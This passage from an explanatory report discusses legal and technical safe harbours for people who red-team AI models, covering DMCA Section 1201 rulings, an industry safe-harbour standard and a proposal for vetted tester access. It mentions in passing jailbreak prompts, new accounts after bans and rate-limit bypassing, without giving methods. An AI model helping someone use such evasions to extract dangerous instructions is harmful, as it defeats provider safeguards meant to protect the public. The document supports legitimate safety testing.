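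Existing US law offers testers only partial protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on AI trustworthiness. It said that the research fell outside the section's scope and that the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the request, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

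According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office's reasoning helps testers because, under it, using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and bypassing rate limits do not by themselves violate Section 1201. Testers may still be liable under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The next round of exemptions is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments.

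In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) also tried to fill the gap by publishing a standard safe harbour that organisations can adopt for good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, and extends the idea to flaws in AI safety and other unintended behaviour.

A company that promises not to sue testers can still suspend their accounts, so Longpre and colleagues also asked for a technical safe harbour, under which companies would not suspend good-faith testers. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve testers in advance and take responsibility for how the testers use their access. Alternatively, companies could run a transparent appeals process for suspended testers. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protections to academic research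 on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought their scope was still unclear.

The main objection to exempting testers from bans is that attackers send the same prompts. In the accounts example, flags would cost an exempt account nothing, so an attacker who had one would again pay 0.05 cents per query. Anthropic names security research programmes among the routes that fraudsters exploit most. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but consider it manageable. Under their proposal, each approving body would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse tied to them, and anyone who broke the rules would lose protection.

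That answer is stronger for legal protection, which a court can withdraw afterwards, than for access, because a ban cannot take back dangerous instructions the model has already given. Advance approval reduces this risk, but Longpre and colleagues warn that companies might approve only a few partners and leave out their critics. Testers without an invitation still depend on ordinary accounts, unlike the assessors now embedded at some AI companies.
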